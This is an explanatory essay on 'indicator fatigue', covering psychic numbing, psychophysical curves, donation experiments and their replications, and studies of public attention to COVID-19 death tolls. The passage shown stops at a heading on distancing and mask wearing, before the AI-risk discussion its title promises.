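# Indicator fatigue: how rising risk numbers stop being noticed, and what that means for measures of AI risk

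## What it means for a warning number to wear out

Governments, scientists and companies publish numbers to show the public how large a danger is, such as death tolls, temperature records, alert levels and, more recently, measures of what AI systems can do. People often pay less attention to such a number as it climbs. In May 2020, as the count of American COVID-19 deaths neared 100,000, the New York Times filled its front page with names of the dead under the headline "U.S. Deaths Near 100,000, an Incalculable Loss". A later headline in the paper was "900,000 Dead, but Many Americans Move On". *There Is Nothing Normal about One Million People Dead from COVID*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, presents the two headlines as a sign of how far the country had come to accept mass death.

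Survey figures show a similar but less dramatic pattern. The share of American adults who followed news of the outbreak very closely fell from 51% in early March 2020 to 35% in early September, according to Pew Research Center data in *Pew* (2020), a Media Confidential blog post. By that October the death toll had passed 200,000. The share later rose from 31% in March 2021 to 37% in January 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Attention to COVID-19 news increased slightly amid omicron surge* (2022).

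### The terms

A risk indicator is a number, level or yes/no event that someone publishes repeatedly to show how large a danger is. Indicator fatigue is a fall in public response to an indicator while the danger it measures stays the same or grows. That last condition is hard to apply because one danger can have several measures that move in different directions. When the American COVID-19 death toll reached one million in May 2022, about 300 people a day were dying, down from a peak of about 3,400 a day in January 2021 (Fortune, 2022). A cumulative toll can only rise, but anyone who followed the daily figure had good reason to worry less than sixteen months before, so less public attention that month is weak evidence of fatigue. A drop in attention at the 900,000 mark would be better evidence, since the country reached it about three months earlier, around the time of the winter surge.

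Salience is how far something stands out and how much people think about it, which is different from how serious they judge it to be. Most smokers know that smoking kills but go for weeks without thinking about it. Normalisation means coming to treat a once-alarming condition as ordinary although it is still harmful. It differs from adaptation, in which people change how they live so that the condition hurts them less. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for unusual weather, describing extreme temperatures under normalisation as "less surprising, but no less consequential".

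Habituation has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. *Habituation to pain*, a review of the research on pain, quotes the standard 2009 definition: "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation". The definition excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles. The "fatigue" in indicator fatigue is therefore only a figure of speech, since reading death tolls doesn't tire the eyes or ears.

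### Five mechanisms that people run together

Writers on this subject tend to use one word, usually "numbness" or "fatigue", for at least five processes. These processes have different causes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Habituation proper depends on repetition. Researchers recognize it in the laboratory because the response returns, at least in part, when they withhold the stimulus for a while. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists this recovery among the standard characteristics, along with a faster or deeper decline when stimulation is more frequent. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that an animal's habituation may also be tied to the place where it learned to ignore the stimulus. If the same holds for published numbers, people should stop noticing a daily figure faster than a yearly one,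 and should notice either one somewhat more after a long gap in publication or a change in presentation. The analogy is loose because a death toll, unlike a laboratory tone, has meaning and is different each time.

People can be less sensitive to large numbers even when hearing them for the first time. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Paul Slovic developed the idea of psychic numbing, a loss of feeling in the face of mass harm. Slovic's narrower term, psychophysical numbing, means that people value each added life less as the total grows. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing*, a web page for general readers, gives the example that the difference between 87 and 88 lives at risk feels like nothing, though the one life matters as much as any other. It compares this to the difficulty of telling 30 lit candles from 31.

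With a shifting baseline, people's sense of normal changes with recent experience, though they may stay fully alert to departures from it. Moore and colleagues estimate that Americans judge the weather against what they lived through roughly two to eight years earlier. A baseline can shift for someone who has never seen a temperature chart, so the shift cannot be a response to a repeated message. It also takes time, because bad conditions must last long enough to seem normal.

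People who have taken shelter from several storms that never came may discount the next warning because they trust the forecaster less. This explanation applies only to predictions, since a count of people who have already died may be inaccurate but cannot be a false alarm. A pause in warnings would reverse habituation, but it should not restore trust in the forecaster, which requires a better record.

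The last mechanism is that a figure gives people little news when it moves as expected. Carbon dioxide in the air above Mauna Loa in Hawaii peaks each May, and each May's peak sets a record. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025) reported a May average of 430.2 parts per million, up 3.5 from the year before, and quoted Ralph Keeling, who directs the measurements: "Another year, another record." UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reported 432.0, up 1.8. Information theory can measure how little such a record adds. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a record that everyone gives a 99% chance carries about 0.014 bits. The news in 2026 was almost entirely the size of the increase, about half that of the year before, rather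 than the record itself.

Online attention seems to follow novelty. *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007) tracked a million users and thousands of news stories on a website and found that attention to a story fades along a curve of the same general shape, at a speed that depends on the medium. It studied single stories rather than figures published every month, so the finding only partly applies to warning numbers. *A topic among others*, which draws on 18 interviews with Finnish journalists, links declining coverage of the pandemic to the way journalists work. But reduced coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because in the four countries that *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* examined, Wikipedia page views and Reddit comments dropped sharply after an early peak while the volume of news stayed high.

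Several of these processes often act at once, and a chart of falling attention does not show which. The Mauna Loa record, for example, repeats, it moves by a fraction of a percent, people have lived with high levels for years, and everyone expects it. Attention also falls for reasons outside the five. According to figures relayed by Media Confidential, the share of Republicans who followed the pandemic very closely fell from 48% to 26% between March and September 2020, while the share of Democrats fell from 53% to 44%. Both groups could see the same national toll. Repetition and size alone would not predict such different declines, and politics presumably explains much of the difference.

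### Felt size and actual size

Of the five mechanisms, only weaker sensitivity to large numbers has an established mathematics, which has an important consequence for any indicator that grows quickly. *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Dyer and Kolic, 2020) sets out the two usual forms. Both come from psychophysics, the study of how sensation varies with the strength of a stimulus.

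The older form, the Weber–Fechner law, starts from the observation that the smallest change a person can notice is proportional to the amount already there. Let S be the actual size of a figure and R its felt size. A small change dS then produces a felt change dR = k dS/S, where k stands for the person's sensitivity. Adding up these changes from S₀, the smallest size that anyone notices, gives

R = k ln(S/S₀).

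When a figure rises from S₁ to S₂, the felt change is k ln(S₂/S₁), which depends only on the ratio because S₀ cancels. If a toll of 10,000 rises by 1,000, the felt change is k ln 1.1, or 0.095k. If a toll of 500,000 rises by the same 1,000, the felt change is k ln 1.002, or 0.002k, which is nearly fifty times smaller. The larger toll would have to rise by 50,000 to produce the same felt change as the first.

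The alternative to the logarithm is a power law, R = cSᵝ, with an exponent β between 0 and 1. Summers and colleagues, whose work Dyer and Kolic cite, found that β = 0.32 best fitted people's responses to statistics of war deaths. At that exponent, adding 1,000 deaths to 10,000 increases the response about fourteen times as much as adding 1,000 to 500,000. The response flattens more slowly under a power law than under a logarithm, but under both, each equal addition to a growing toll has less effect than the one before.

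If a figure grows by a fixed amount a at every release, the perceived increase each time is k ln(1 + a/S), where S is the figure before the release and k is a constant. This is close to ka/S once S is large, so the perceived increase shrinks towards zero as the figure grows. If the figure instead doubles at every release, the perceived increase is always k ln 2, or about 0.69k.

| Release | Steady series | Felt step (in units of k) | Doubling series | Felt step (in units of k) |
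|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | | 10,000 | |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.69 | 20,000 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.41 | 40,000 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.29 | 80,000 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 0.22 | 160,000 | 0.69 |

The doubling series does even better under the power law, because each doubling multiplies felt size by 2ᵝ. When β is 0.32, that factor is about 1.25, so each felt step is about a quarter larger than the one before.

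Weak sensitivity to size therefore explains well why interest fades in a toll that grows by similar amounts each week. It cannot by itself explain fading interest in a series that doubles on schedule, because alarm at such a series should rise at a steady rate or faster. If the public stops noticing anyway, there must be another cause. A likely one is low news value. The fifth doubling may feel as large as the first, but people who have already seen four expect it.

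The derivation depends on two assumptions that critics could dispute. The first is that felt size keeps rising, however slowly. *Compassion Fade* proposes that the value people place on saving lives may level off and then decline as numbers grow, and *The Risks We Dread* predicts that fear for one's own community rises between a threat to 10 people and a threat to 100 but barely changes between 100 and 1,000. If felt size levels off or declines, even a doubling series could lose its force through size alone. The second assumption concerns which number people respond to. Dyer and Kolic fitted their curves to daily deaths, not to the running total. If an epidemic kills the same number every day, the daily measure gives no felt step, while the total keeps setting records.

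### Attention, emotion, judged risk and action

Claims that the public has gone numb are hard to assess without knowing what the researchers measured. Some studies measure attention, through page views, the volume of social media posts or survey questions about following the news. Others measure emotion, often by counting emotional words. Others measure judged risk, by asking people how likely or how serious a danger is. Still others measure action, such as giving money, taking shelter, wearing a mask or pressing for a law.

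Noticing and feeling can move in opposite directions. In the tweets from spring 2020 that Dyer and Kolic analysed, words about death became more frequent while emotional words became rarer, so by these measures the public was noticing more and feeling less. Moore and colleagues found that people soon stopped remarking on repeated extreme temperatures, but that the extremes kept worsening their mood. A person can also stop feeling anything about the deaths while still believing that they ought to matter. In *Experiences of Online COVID-19 Information Acquisition among Persons with Type 2 Diabetes*, an interview study, one participant said of reading daily death rates, "You end up getting blind to it and kind of stop caring," but added that this did not feel right.

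Researchers often measure one of the four and draw conclusions about another. Dyer and Kolic infer from fading emotional language that the public may have become less perceptive of the risk, on the theory that feeling drives judgements of danger more than analysis does. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, counted anxious words in tweets and offered the result as an explanation for why people disregarded health guidance. Neither study measured how large people thought the risk was or what they did. The inferences may be right, but they are the weakest part of both papers.

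### When it is reasonable to stop noticing

Paying less attention to a warning is not always a failure. Dissegna and colleagues describe habituation as the ability to learn to ignore irrelevant stimuli, which make up most of what reaches an animal's senses. An animal without that ability would be worse off. Stevens and colleagues make a similar point about fear, that some desensitisation lets people carry on with everyday tasks when they would otherwise be constantly anxious. They cite a study from a region of Mexico which found that negative emotion on Twitter declined as violence rose.

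Ignoring a figure is easiest to defend when it contains no new information. Someone who already expects next May's carbon dioxide record, and has taken it into account, loses nothing by skipping the announcement. Inattention is also defensible when people have adapted, so that the same level of the indicator now goes with less harm. And it can be sensible when the reader can do nothing about the danger, since worry is itself harmful and attention given to one problem is not available for another.

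Each defence rests on a testable factual claim, and Moore and colleagues tested the one about adaptation. If people had adapted to unusual heat and cold, the effect on their mood should have faded along with their comments about the weather. The effect persisted after five to ten years of exposure, and the researchers concluded that Americans had come to see the extremes as normal without adapting to them. Mood on social media is a narrow measure of harm, but the result is evidence against the view that people stopped commenting because they had adapted.

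People are often right that they can do nothing about a risk individually, even when a whole population could act on it. No single reader can lower the concentration of carbon dioxide, but governments can, and Moore and colleagues point to earlier research in which policy advances mainly while public attention is focused on a problem. When many people each sensibly decide to look away, they can therefore remove the pressure that would have made looking worthwhile. A warning number can also measure danger to people other than the reader. The Scientific American piece argues that the return to normal suited people who could work from home in relative safety, at the expense of those who had to work or study in person. Two years into the pandemic, PBS reported, an average of more than 1,000 Americans a day were still dying of COVID-19. By then the toll may well have held no useful news for a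 reader at low risk, but it measured deaths across the whole country rather than that reader's own risk.

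## Experiments on how people value growing numbers of lives

The idea that mass death dulls feeling came from survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Lifton studied them for his book *Death in Life* (1967), and some told him that they very quickly "ceased to feel". He called this psychic numbing. It helped rescue workers keep working among the dead and injured, because they had turned off their emotions.

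Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, applied Lifton's term to people who only read about distant deaths. He asked why governments and publics had ignored one genocide after another, and argued that large numbers fail to stir the feelings that move people to help. This numbness differs from that of Hiroshima survivors, who had strong feelings and lost them, whereas a newspaper reader may never have had any. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, called the effect they measured psychophysical numbing to distinguish it from what Lifton described.

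### Refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran three studies with American students. In the first, 54 undergraduates imagined that they were officials of a small developing country with programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a plan to fix roads or create jobs, rather than with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small camp's programme averaged 0.45 and the large camp's −0.20, a modest gap on that scale. Nearly all the students then confirmed that both programmes would save the same number of people. When the researchers next asked where it was better to save lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

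The second study produced a much larger effect. The researchers asked 162 students about sending a plane whose equipment could keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane in 93% of cases when the camp was small and 59% when it was large. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp, since they had a good reason to prefer small camps.

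The students in the second study seem to have responded mostly to the share of the sick whom the plane would help, which was 45% in a small camp and 2% in a large one. This suggests a simpler rule than the Weber–Fechner pattern, which the results also look like and in which an addition counts for less against a larger background. In a large camp, the plane could help 1,500 people, which implies about 75,000 sick in all. About 71,000 of them lacked water when other countries were already meeting 5% of the need, and about 5,000 when they were meeting 93%. If students had been reacting to the number of people still in danger, their ratings should have differed a great deal between these scenarios. Yet a camp with plenty of earlier aid scored only about half a point higher on average than one with little, while the size of the camp moved the rating by almost two points.

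Slovic describes another experiment that supports the same conclusion. Students gave more support to airport safety equipment that would save 98% of 150 people at risk than to equipment that would save 150 people. Even saving 85% of the 150 drew more support than saving 150. People can easily see that 98% is close to the maximum, but it is hard to judge whether 150 lives is a lot or a little.

In the third study, 165 students played the chair of a charitable foundation and stated how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million. Of these students, 65% set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same minimum for every disease, with a median of 100 lives.

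The effect shrank when the researchers changed the presentation. They showed the same students three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, and 60% ranked the treatments by that number, while only 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also report that Summers and colleagues had found that the felt size of war losses grew as a power of the number of deaths, with an exponent of 0.32. Expressing the same losses as deaths per day instead of deaths per war raised the exponent to 0.99, so felt size grew almost exactly in proportion to the deaths.

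### One child and many

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used real money instead of hypothetical choices. The researchers paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate any of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Others had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In each of three studies, the researchers also tried something that might make people think more and feel less.

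| People in the study | Average gift, statistics | Average gift, Rokia | What the researchers changed | Gift to Rokia after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | $1.17 | $2.83 | Donors first read that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics | $1.36 |
| 159 | $1.14 | $2.38 | The letter about Rokia also carried the statistics | $1.43 |
| 165 | $1.45 | $2.34 | Donors first did arithmetic, not questions about their feelings | $1.19 |

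None of the changes the researchers tested in the statistics letter raised gifts to the statistical victims. The lesson about inconsistency made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to Rokia. A further study with 99 people tested whether the wording of the lesson had influenced giving. One version said that people react "more" to individuals, and the other said that they react "less" to statistics. Average gifts were all between $1.00 and $1.43, and the differences were not significant.

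Small and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a single child arouses sympathy, which careful thought then weakens. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence about donations. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, but feelings and donations were more closely correlated among those who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). Rokia's letter also had a face, a name and a story as well as only one person in it, so comparing it with the statistics can't isolate the effect of number.

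In an experiment Slovic describes, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked for contributions to treat either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same target of 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). People gave more for the single child than for all eight. Daniel Västfjäll, Ellen Peters and Slovic compared one child with two. They invited one group of Swedish students to give their earnings from another experiment to Rokia, a second group to give to a boy named Moussa, and a third to give to both children together. The students who saw both children gave less and felt less positive about giving. The correlation between feelings and gifts was 0.52 for either child alone and 0.19 for the pair. The claim that compassion starts to fade with the second victim comes from this experiment.

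### Four curves

Slovic sorted these findings by drawing curves that relate the number of lives, N, to the value people place on saving them. He offered two of the curves as accounts of how people ought to value lives. One is a straight line, on which every life counts equally, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. The other bends upwards, on the grounds that very large losses can destroy a whole community as well as the people in it.

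His third curve rises quickly and then flattens, so each further life adds less. His last curve is highest at a single life, begins to fall at two and eventually collapses, at which point the dead are "a statistic". He thought this collapse explained apathy towards genocide better than the flattening curve did. If the curve only flattened, people would respond strongly to the early deaths and keep responding as the toll grew, which the public didn't do in Rwanda or Darfur.

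The straight line has more support than the argument about numbing implies. It fits the rankings by students who ordered treatments by lives saved, and the results for war deaths expressed per day. It is also closer to what people did when Kogut and Ritov made them choose between one child and the other seven in the group, where 69% chose the seven. None of the results described here fit the upward bend. The flattening curve fits the results for war deaths expressed per war and, more loosely, those for refugee camps and diseases, though a preference for high percentages would explain the camp and disease results equally well.

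Only the experiments with one, two and eight children directly test the collapse, and going from eight children to 800,000 Rwandans is a long extrapolation. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also presents as evidence of a decrease the finding that people are less willing to help a fixed number of victims when more are in need. But this finding doesn't show whether concern decreases or only levels off. Someone whose concern levels off would also see less point in saving 1,500 people out of 75,000 than 1,500 out of 3,300, while still caring more about the larger disaster as a whole.

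### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The finding that people give more to a named child has not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists the registered replication by Maier and colleagues as failed. Maier and colleagues found "no empirical support for the identifiable victim effect". They estimated partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in gifts that the type of victim explains, at 0.000 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.003), compared with 0.06 in the first study by Small and colleagues.

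A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found only a weak average effect, a correlation of 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and put the corrected correlation at 0.002. Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans online and found that people offered no more to one child than to eight, whether or not they saw names and pictures. Participants only imagined having $5 to give, which may be a poor test of compassion, but the original experiment, with 120 participants, also used hypothetical gifts.

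The evidence from the refugee camp study is mixed. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, set out to repeat the first two studies. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* reports that three attempts to repeat the first study failed and found the opposite effect, with people valuing the programme more when the total was larger. Ziano and colleagues call this sensitization. The first study was the weakest of the three, with 54 students and a gap of about two-thirds of a point, so its failure weakens the theory less than a failure of the second would. Still, the original finding on the choice between 4,500 out of 11,000 and 4,500 out of 250,000 is not settled.

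After these results, Slovic (2024) argued again in *Valuing life* that people protect a single life vigorously when it is the only one at risk, but value the same life less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. His milder claim, that concern grows more slowly than the number of victims, is still plausible, although the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The stronger claim, that people care less about two victims than about one, now has little support beyond the original small studies.

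### Different totals are not a rising total

Even if every one of these experiments had replicated perfectly, they would be weak evidence on whether people tire of a number. Each compares responses to different totals at one moment. Small and colleagues gave each person a single letter. The students who rated the camps saw several sizes, but in a mixed order and in one sitting, and no camp grew. A donor who gives $1.17 after reading about three million hungry children has not grown tired of the figure, because she first saw it a minute earlier.

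To show indicator fatigue, researchers would need to give the same people successive releases of one rising total, measure their response each time, and find that it fell by more than the shape of the curve explains or that it recovered after a pause. None of the experiments here did this. Using the flattening curve to predict responses over months assumes that someone who hears "100,000" after weeks of smaller figures reacts like someone who hears it without the earlier figures.

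That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A published series puts this week's total next to last week's, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found the least numbing when students could compare figures side by side, so a series might produce less numbing than a single figure does.

In an account published by the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from 5 deaths to 50 passes many remembered events, while a rise from 50,000 to 50,045 passes hardly any. Sensitivity should therefore differ between countries, with a medium-sized disaster seeming especially shocking in a place like the United Kingdom that is not used to mass deaths. If this is right, months of high tolls would fill people's memories with large figures, and a toll that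 once looked terrible would come to look ordinary. Both the size of the toll and repeated exposure to high tolls would then weaken people's response to further deaths. This prediction about one country over time is inferred from Olivola's model, and testing it would require following the same population through a long disaster.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

In 2017, Slovic and colleagues did follow a response over time when they studied the reaction to a news photograph. Newspapers around the world had printed the photograph in September 2015. It showed Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned as his family tried to reach Europe. By then the war in Syria had been killing people for more than four years. *‘The more who die, the less we care’* (Sutton, 2020) reports a talk in which Slovic presented the findings. Web searches for "Syria" and "refugees" spiked after the photograph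 appeared, and donations to the Swedish Red Cross for Syrian refugees surged. Both soon fell back to about their earlier level, although the war continued and refugees kept fleeing.

This drop in donations is closer to indicator fatigue than any of the laboratory results, because people responded less while the danger continued. But it is an observation of one event without a comparison group. Donations are also an imperfect measure of how much people care over time. Someone who gave in September but not in October may care as much as before and think that she has done her part. The fading effect of a photograph is also not direct evidence of how people stop responding to a monthly figure.

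Slovic attributes the drop to people feeling there was nothing more they could do, rather than to repetition. He said that after seeing an image, people feel connected for a time and ask what else they can do, and if the answer seems to be nothing, the feeling dies down. If he is right, a charity or government might have kept more of people's concern by offering a next step within those weeks, and this could be tested.

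### Rules that act when feeling does not

Slovic concluded in 2007 that vivid reporting can help but that societies can't depend on it, because feelings favour individual victims, sensational stories and places close to home. He argued that societies must rely on moral argument and international law instead, though he acknowledged that the main attempt, the Genocide Convention, had failed. The United Nations adopted the convention in 1948, but governments have mostly violated it. The United States took 40 years to ratify a weakened version, after Senator William Proxmire had made 3,211 speeches in favour of the treaty. One objection had been that it didn't make clear how many deaths should trigger action.

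To counter psychic numbing, Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013), in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, propose rules that governments would adopt in advance. The UN Security Council could authorise force for any atrocity above a set scale and keep the power to cancel the authorisation afterwards. Countries could pass laws that automatically impose sanctions or raise foreign aid in a humanitarian catastrophe, and require a large majority to stop the aid. In their illustration, a UN investigation opens automatically at 10 deaths, and the investigators gain further powers at 100. They argue for a plain count because any more subjective test could let numbness affect the decision again. They also want warning systems that act early, before the death toll is large enough to cause numbing.

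They argue that politicians may accept such rules more readily if the rules correct a failure of judgement without overriding anyone's interests. This part of their political case depends on the psychology, so the failed replications weaken it. Governments also have reasons to stay out that are unrelated to numbness, and Slovic listed several in his 2020 talk, including danger, cost and the priority of national security. A government that stays out for those reasons will resist an automatic trigger or look for a way to switch it off.

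But the proposal rests only on the premise that public concern is an unreliable signal of how bad things are, which is weaker than the claim that compassion collapses at the second victim. The public response to the photograph of Alan Kurdi supports the weaker premise. Deaths are also hard to count, and estimates for Darfur in 2005 ran from 60,000 to 400,000. Even that much uncertainty wouldn't affect a threshold of 10 or 100 deaths, because the lowest estimate was hundreds of times higher.

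## COVID-19 death tolls, 2020 to 2022

Unlike the totals in the valuation experiments, the American COVID-19 death toll rose in front of the same public for more than two years, which makes it a better place to look for indicator fatigue. It is also harder to interpret, because public health rules, medicine and politics all changed over the same period.

### The toll and the attention it drew

The US toll neared 100,000 in May 2020, had passed 200,000 by October and stood at 580,000 on 9 May 2021, according to figures that Stevens and colleagues quote. It reached one million a year later. So about 480,000 Americans died in the year after the New York Times printed its page of names, and about 420,000 in the year after that.

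In Pew's surveys, a larger share of adults followed the news very closely in January 2022, when total deaths were approaching 900,000 and the omicron variant was spreading, than in March 2021. If the rising total had been wearing people out, the share should have fallen. People seem to have reacted to the surge, which shows up in daily deaths long before it makes much difference to the total.

*COVID-19 media coverage decreasing despite deepening crisis* (Pearman, Boykoff and colleagues, 2021) reported that press coverage had shrunk since the initial surge of early 2020, while public attention to the pandemic stayed high compared with other issues. The four-country study seems to show the reverse, since page views and Reddit comments collapsed while the volume of news held up. Both findings can be right, because a subject can lose most of its early audience and still get more attention than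 any other, and newsrooms can keep publishing at full volume for months before they cut back.

The Finnish journalists interviewed for *A topic among others* described how they cut back their coverage. One editor-in-chief said that staff returned from their holidays in summer 2021, agreed that everyone was "so damn tired" of the virus, and began discussing whether to scale down the coverage. A news editor found the coverage "numbing" for journalists as well as readers, and described deciding each day whether other news should stay at the end of the television bulletin or the bottom of the website, or move into the main news. Editors were partly guessing at their readers' mood from their own. When they move a death toll down the page, fewer people see it, and in a survey of attention this looks the same as readers losing interest.

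### Twelve countries on Twitter

Dyer and Kolic collected about 19 million original tweets about the virus, posted between March and mid-June 2020 by some 3.7 million users in twelve countries. They used a program to count the words in each tweet that appeared on lists such as Death, Anger and Anxiety, then compared each country's daily average with the usual rate of those words on Twitter.

Emotional words peaked in mid-to-late March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic and many governments restricted public life, and then declined in every country. Death words kept rising, and so did the markers of analytical writing that the program could score in English. On days with more deaths, people used more death words and fewer angry and anxious ones. Words about sadness and risk, however, showed no common trend across the countries. This pattern fits a public that had become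 less angry and frightened better than one that had stopped feeling anything.

The researchers also tested whether people were talking about death with less emotion. For each country they built a series of networks, linking two words whenever both appeared in the same tweet, and measured how separate the death words were from the emotional ones. If large tolls numb people, the two groups should separate more on days with more deaths. This pattern was clear in the United States, Britain, Canada and Colombia. Averaged over all twelve countries, the correlation between deaths and separation was almost three times as strong as in networks the researchers had randomly rewired. But it was weak in Argentina, India and Spain, and in Chile and Mexico it was nearly as strong in the random networks as in the real ones.

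Word lists also ignore context. The program counted "positive" as an emotional word when people were mostly writing about test results, and "panic" when they were mostly writing about panic-buying. People discussed panic-buying mainly in March, so part of the later fall in emotional language may only mean that they had moved on to other topics. Official and corporate accounts cause a similar problem, since a health department that posts the day's death count in neutral prose adds death words without emotional ones. Dyer and Kolic accept that such accounts, and bots, probably explain part of their result.

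The researchers attribute the pattern to psychophysical numbing, in which each further death provokes less feeling. But if feeling depended on the number of daily deaths, it should have returned wherever deaths fell. Emotional language declined in much the same way in all twelve countries, although their epidemics ran on different schedules. Shock fading over time would explain this better than the growing death toll. The researchers cite work by Bhatia and colleagues, who found that unexpected events draw stronger emotional responses on Twitter than expected ones, and by April a deadly pandemic was no longer unexpected.

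In the second half of the study, Dyer and Kolic measured attention, using the frequency of death words to represent how large each day's death toll felt. They fitted the logarithmic and power-law formulas to each country's data after removing spikes with other causes, such as the tweets that followed the murder of George Floyd.

| Country | Sensitivity k (logarithm) | Share of variation the logarithm explains | Exponent β (power law) |
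|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1.04 | 42% | 0.16 |
| Australia | 1.04 | 28% | 0.36 |
| Mexico | 0.85 | 78% | 0.14 |
| United States | 0.79 | 68% | 0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 0.75 | 56% | 0.36 |
| Colombia | 0.60 | 41% | 0.11 |
| Canada | 0.60 | 68% | 0.29 |
| Chile | 0.58 | 40% | 0.09 |
| Nigeria | 0.46 | 15% | 0.10 |
| India | 0.33 | 54% | 0.13 |
| South Africa | 0.28 | 17% | 0.09 |
| Spain | no significant fit | 0% | no significant fit |

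An exponent of 0.31 means that a tenfold rise in daily deaths roughly doubled the American score for death words. In Chile the same rise would have increased the score by only about a fifth. The exponents for Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are close to the 0.32 that Summers and colleagues found in the laboratory for war deaths. The other seven countries with a significant fit have exponents half that size or smaller. The logarithmic formula also gives a threshold below which deaths draw no extra notice, which was about four deaths a day in the United States, five in Britain and less than one everywhere else.

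The logarithmic and power-law curves fitted better than a straight line, but by less than the laboratory evidence would suggest. The average error was 0.149 for the logarithm, 0.151 for the power law and 0.160 for the straight line. The gap was wider for the United States, at 0.126 against 0.179 for the straight line. The straight line fitted best in three of the twelve countries.

Neither formula contains a term for time. If either held exactly, 500 deaths in a day would draw as much talk in June as in April. So the better the formulas fit, the less fatigue there can have been, at least in attention over these three months. They describe a public that kept responding to the daily count, though less than proportionally, until a few weeks after the American total passed 100,000.

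### Whether alarming news stopped alarming people

Stevens and colleagues studied news stories and tweets up to 2 December 2020 and made a bolder claim, that as the death toll rose "news articles seemingly lost their ability to elicit anxiety among readers". They sampled 1,465 of 1.4 million tweets, aiming for 32 a week. Each sampled tweet linked to a news story about COVID-19 in the United States. A program scored each story and each tweet by the percentage of anxiety words in it, such as "worried" and "threatens". The researchers then sorted the tweets into four bands according to the national death toll on the day of the tweet.

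Most tweets contained no anxiety words, so the analysis has two parts. One part estimates the odds that a tweet contained any. In the lowest band of deaths, each extra percentage point of anxiety words in the story multiplied those odds by 2.65. The table shows how this multiplier changed across the bands, and its last column is 2.65 times the interaction for each band.

| US deaths on the day | Odds of an anxious tweet, relative to the lowest band | Interaction: change in the story's effect | p-value of the interaction | Story's effect on the odds |
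|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 22,253 | 1 | | | 2.65 |
| 22,253 to 133,665 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.88 |
| 133,666 to 193,321 | 0.41 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 3.50 |
| 193,322 or more | 0.42 | 1.90 | 0.18 | 5.04 |

The odds of an anxious tweet fell by more than half in the top two bands, and those results are statistically significant. But people can tweet less anxiously for many reasons. If the news lost its power to alarm, a frightening story should have affected its readers less at a high toll than at a low one. The interaction tests this, and a value below 1 would mean a weaker effect. None of the three values is significantly different from 1, and the two for the highest tolls are above it. Taken at face value, frightening stories were most closely tied to anxious tweets when the toll was highest. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that, since the range for the top band runs from 0.75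 to 4.83, but they don't support the headline either.

The other part of the analysis covers only the tweets that contained anxiety words and measures how many each one had. All three interactions suggest a weaker effect, and the strongest, 0.61 in the third band, narrowly misses significance at p = 0.06. This is the best evidence for the claim, and Stevens and colleagues describe it as an emerging trend. In the same calculation, anxious tweets contained more anxiety words in the second band than in the first.

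Even the solid result, the fall in anxious tweets, is hard to attribute to the death toll. A cumulative toll only goes up, so each band of deaths also covers a different part of the year, and the effect of the toll is hard to separate from other changes over time. The odds of an anxious tweet dropped between the second and third bands, then stayed level while the count kept rising until December. The stories that people shared also contained fewer anxiety words as the toll rose. Either reporters had begun to write more calmly or people had begun to choose calmer stories, and either change would make tweets calmer even if readers felt as much as before.

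### Distancing fell and mask wearing rose

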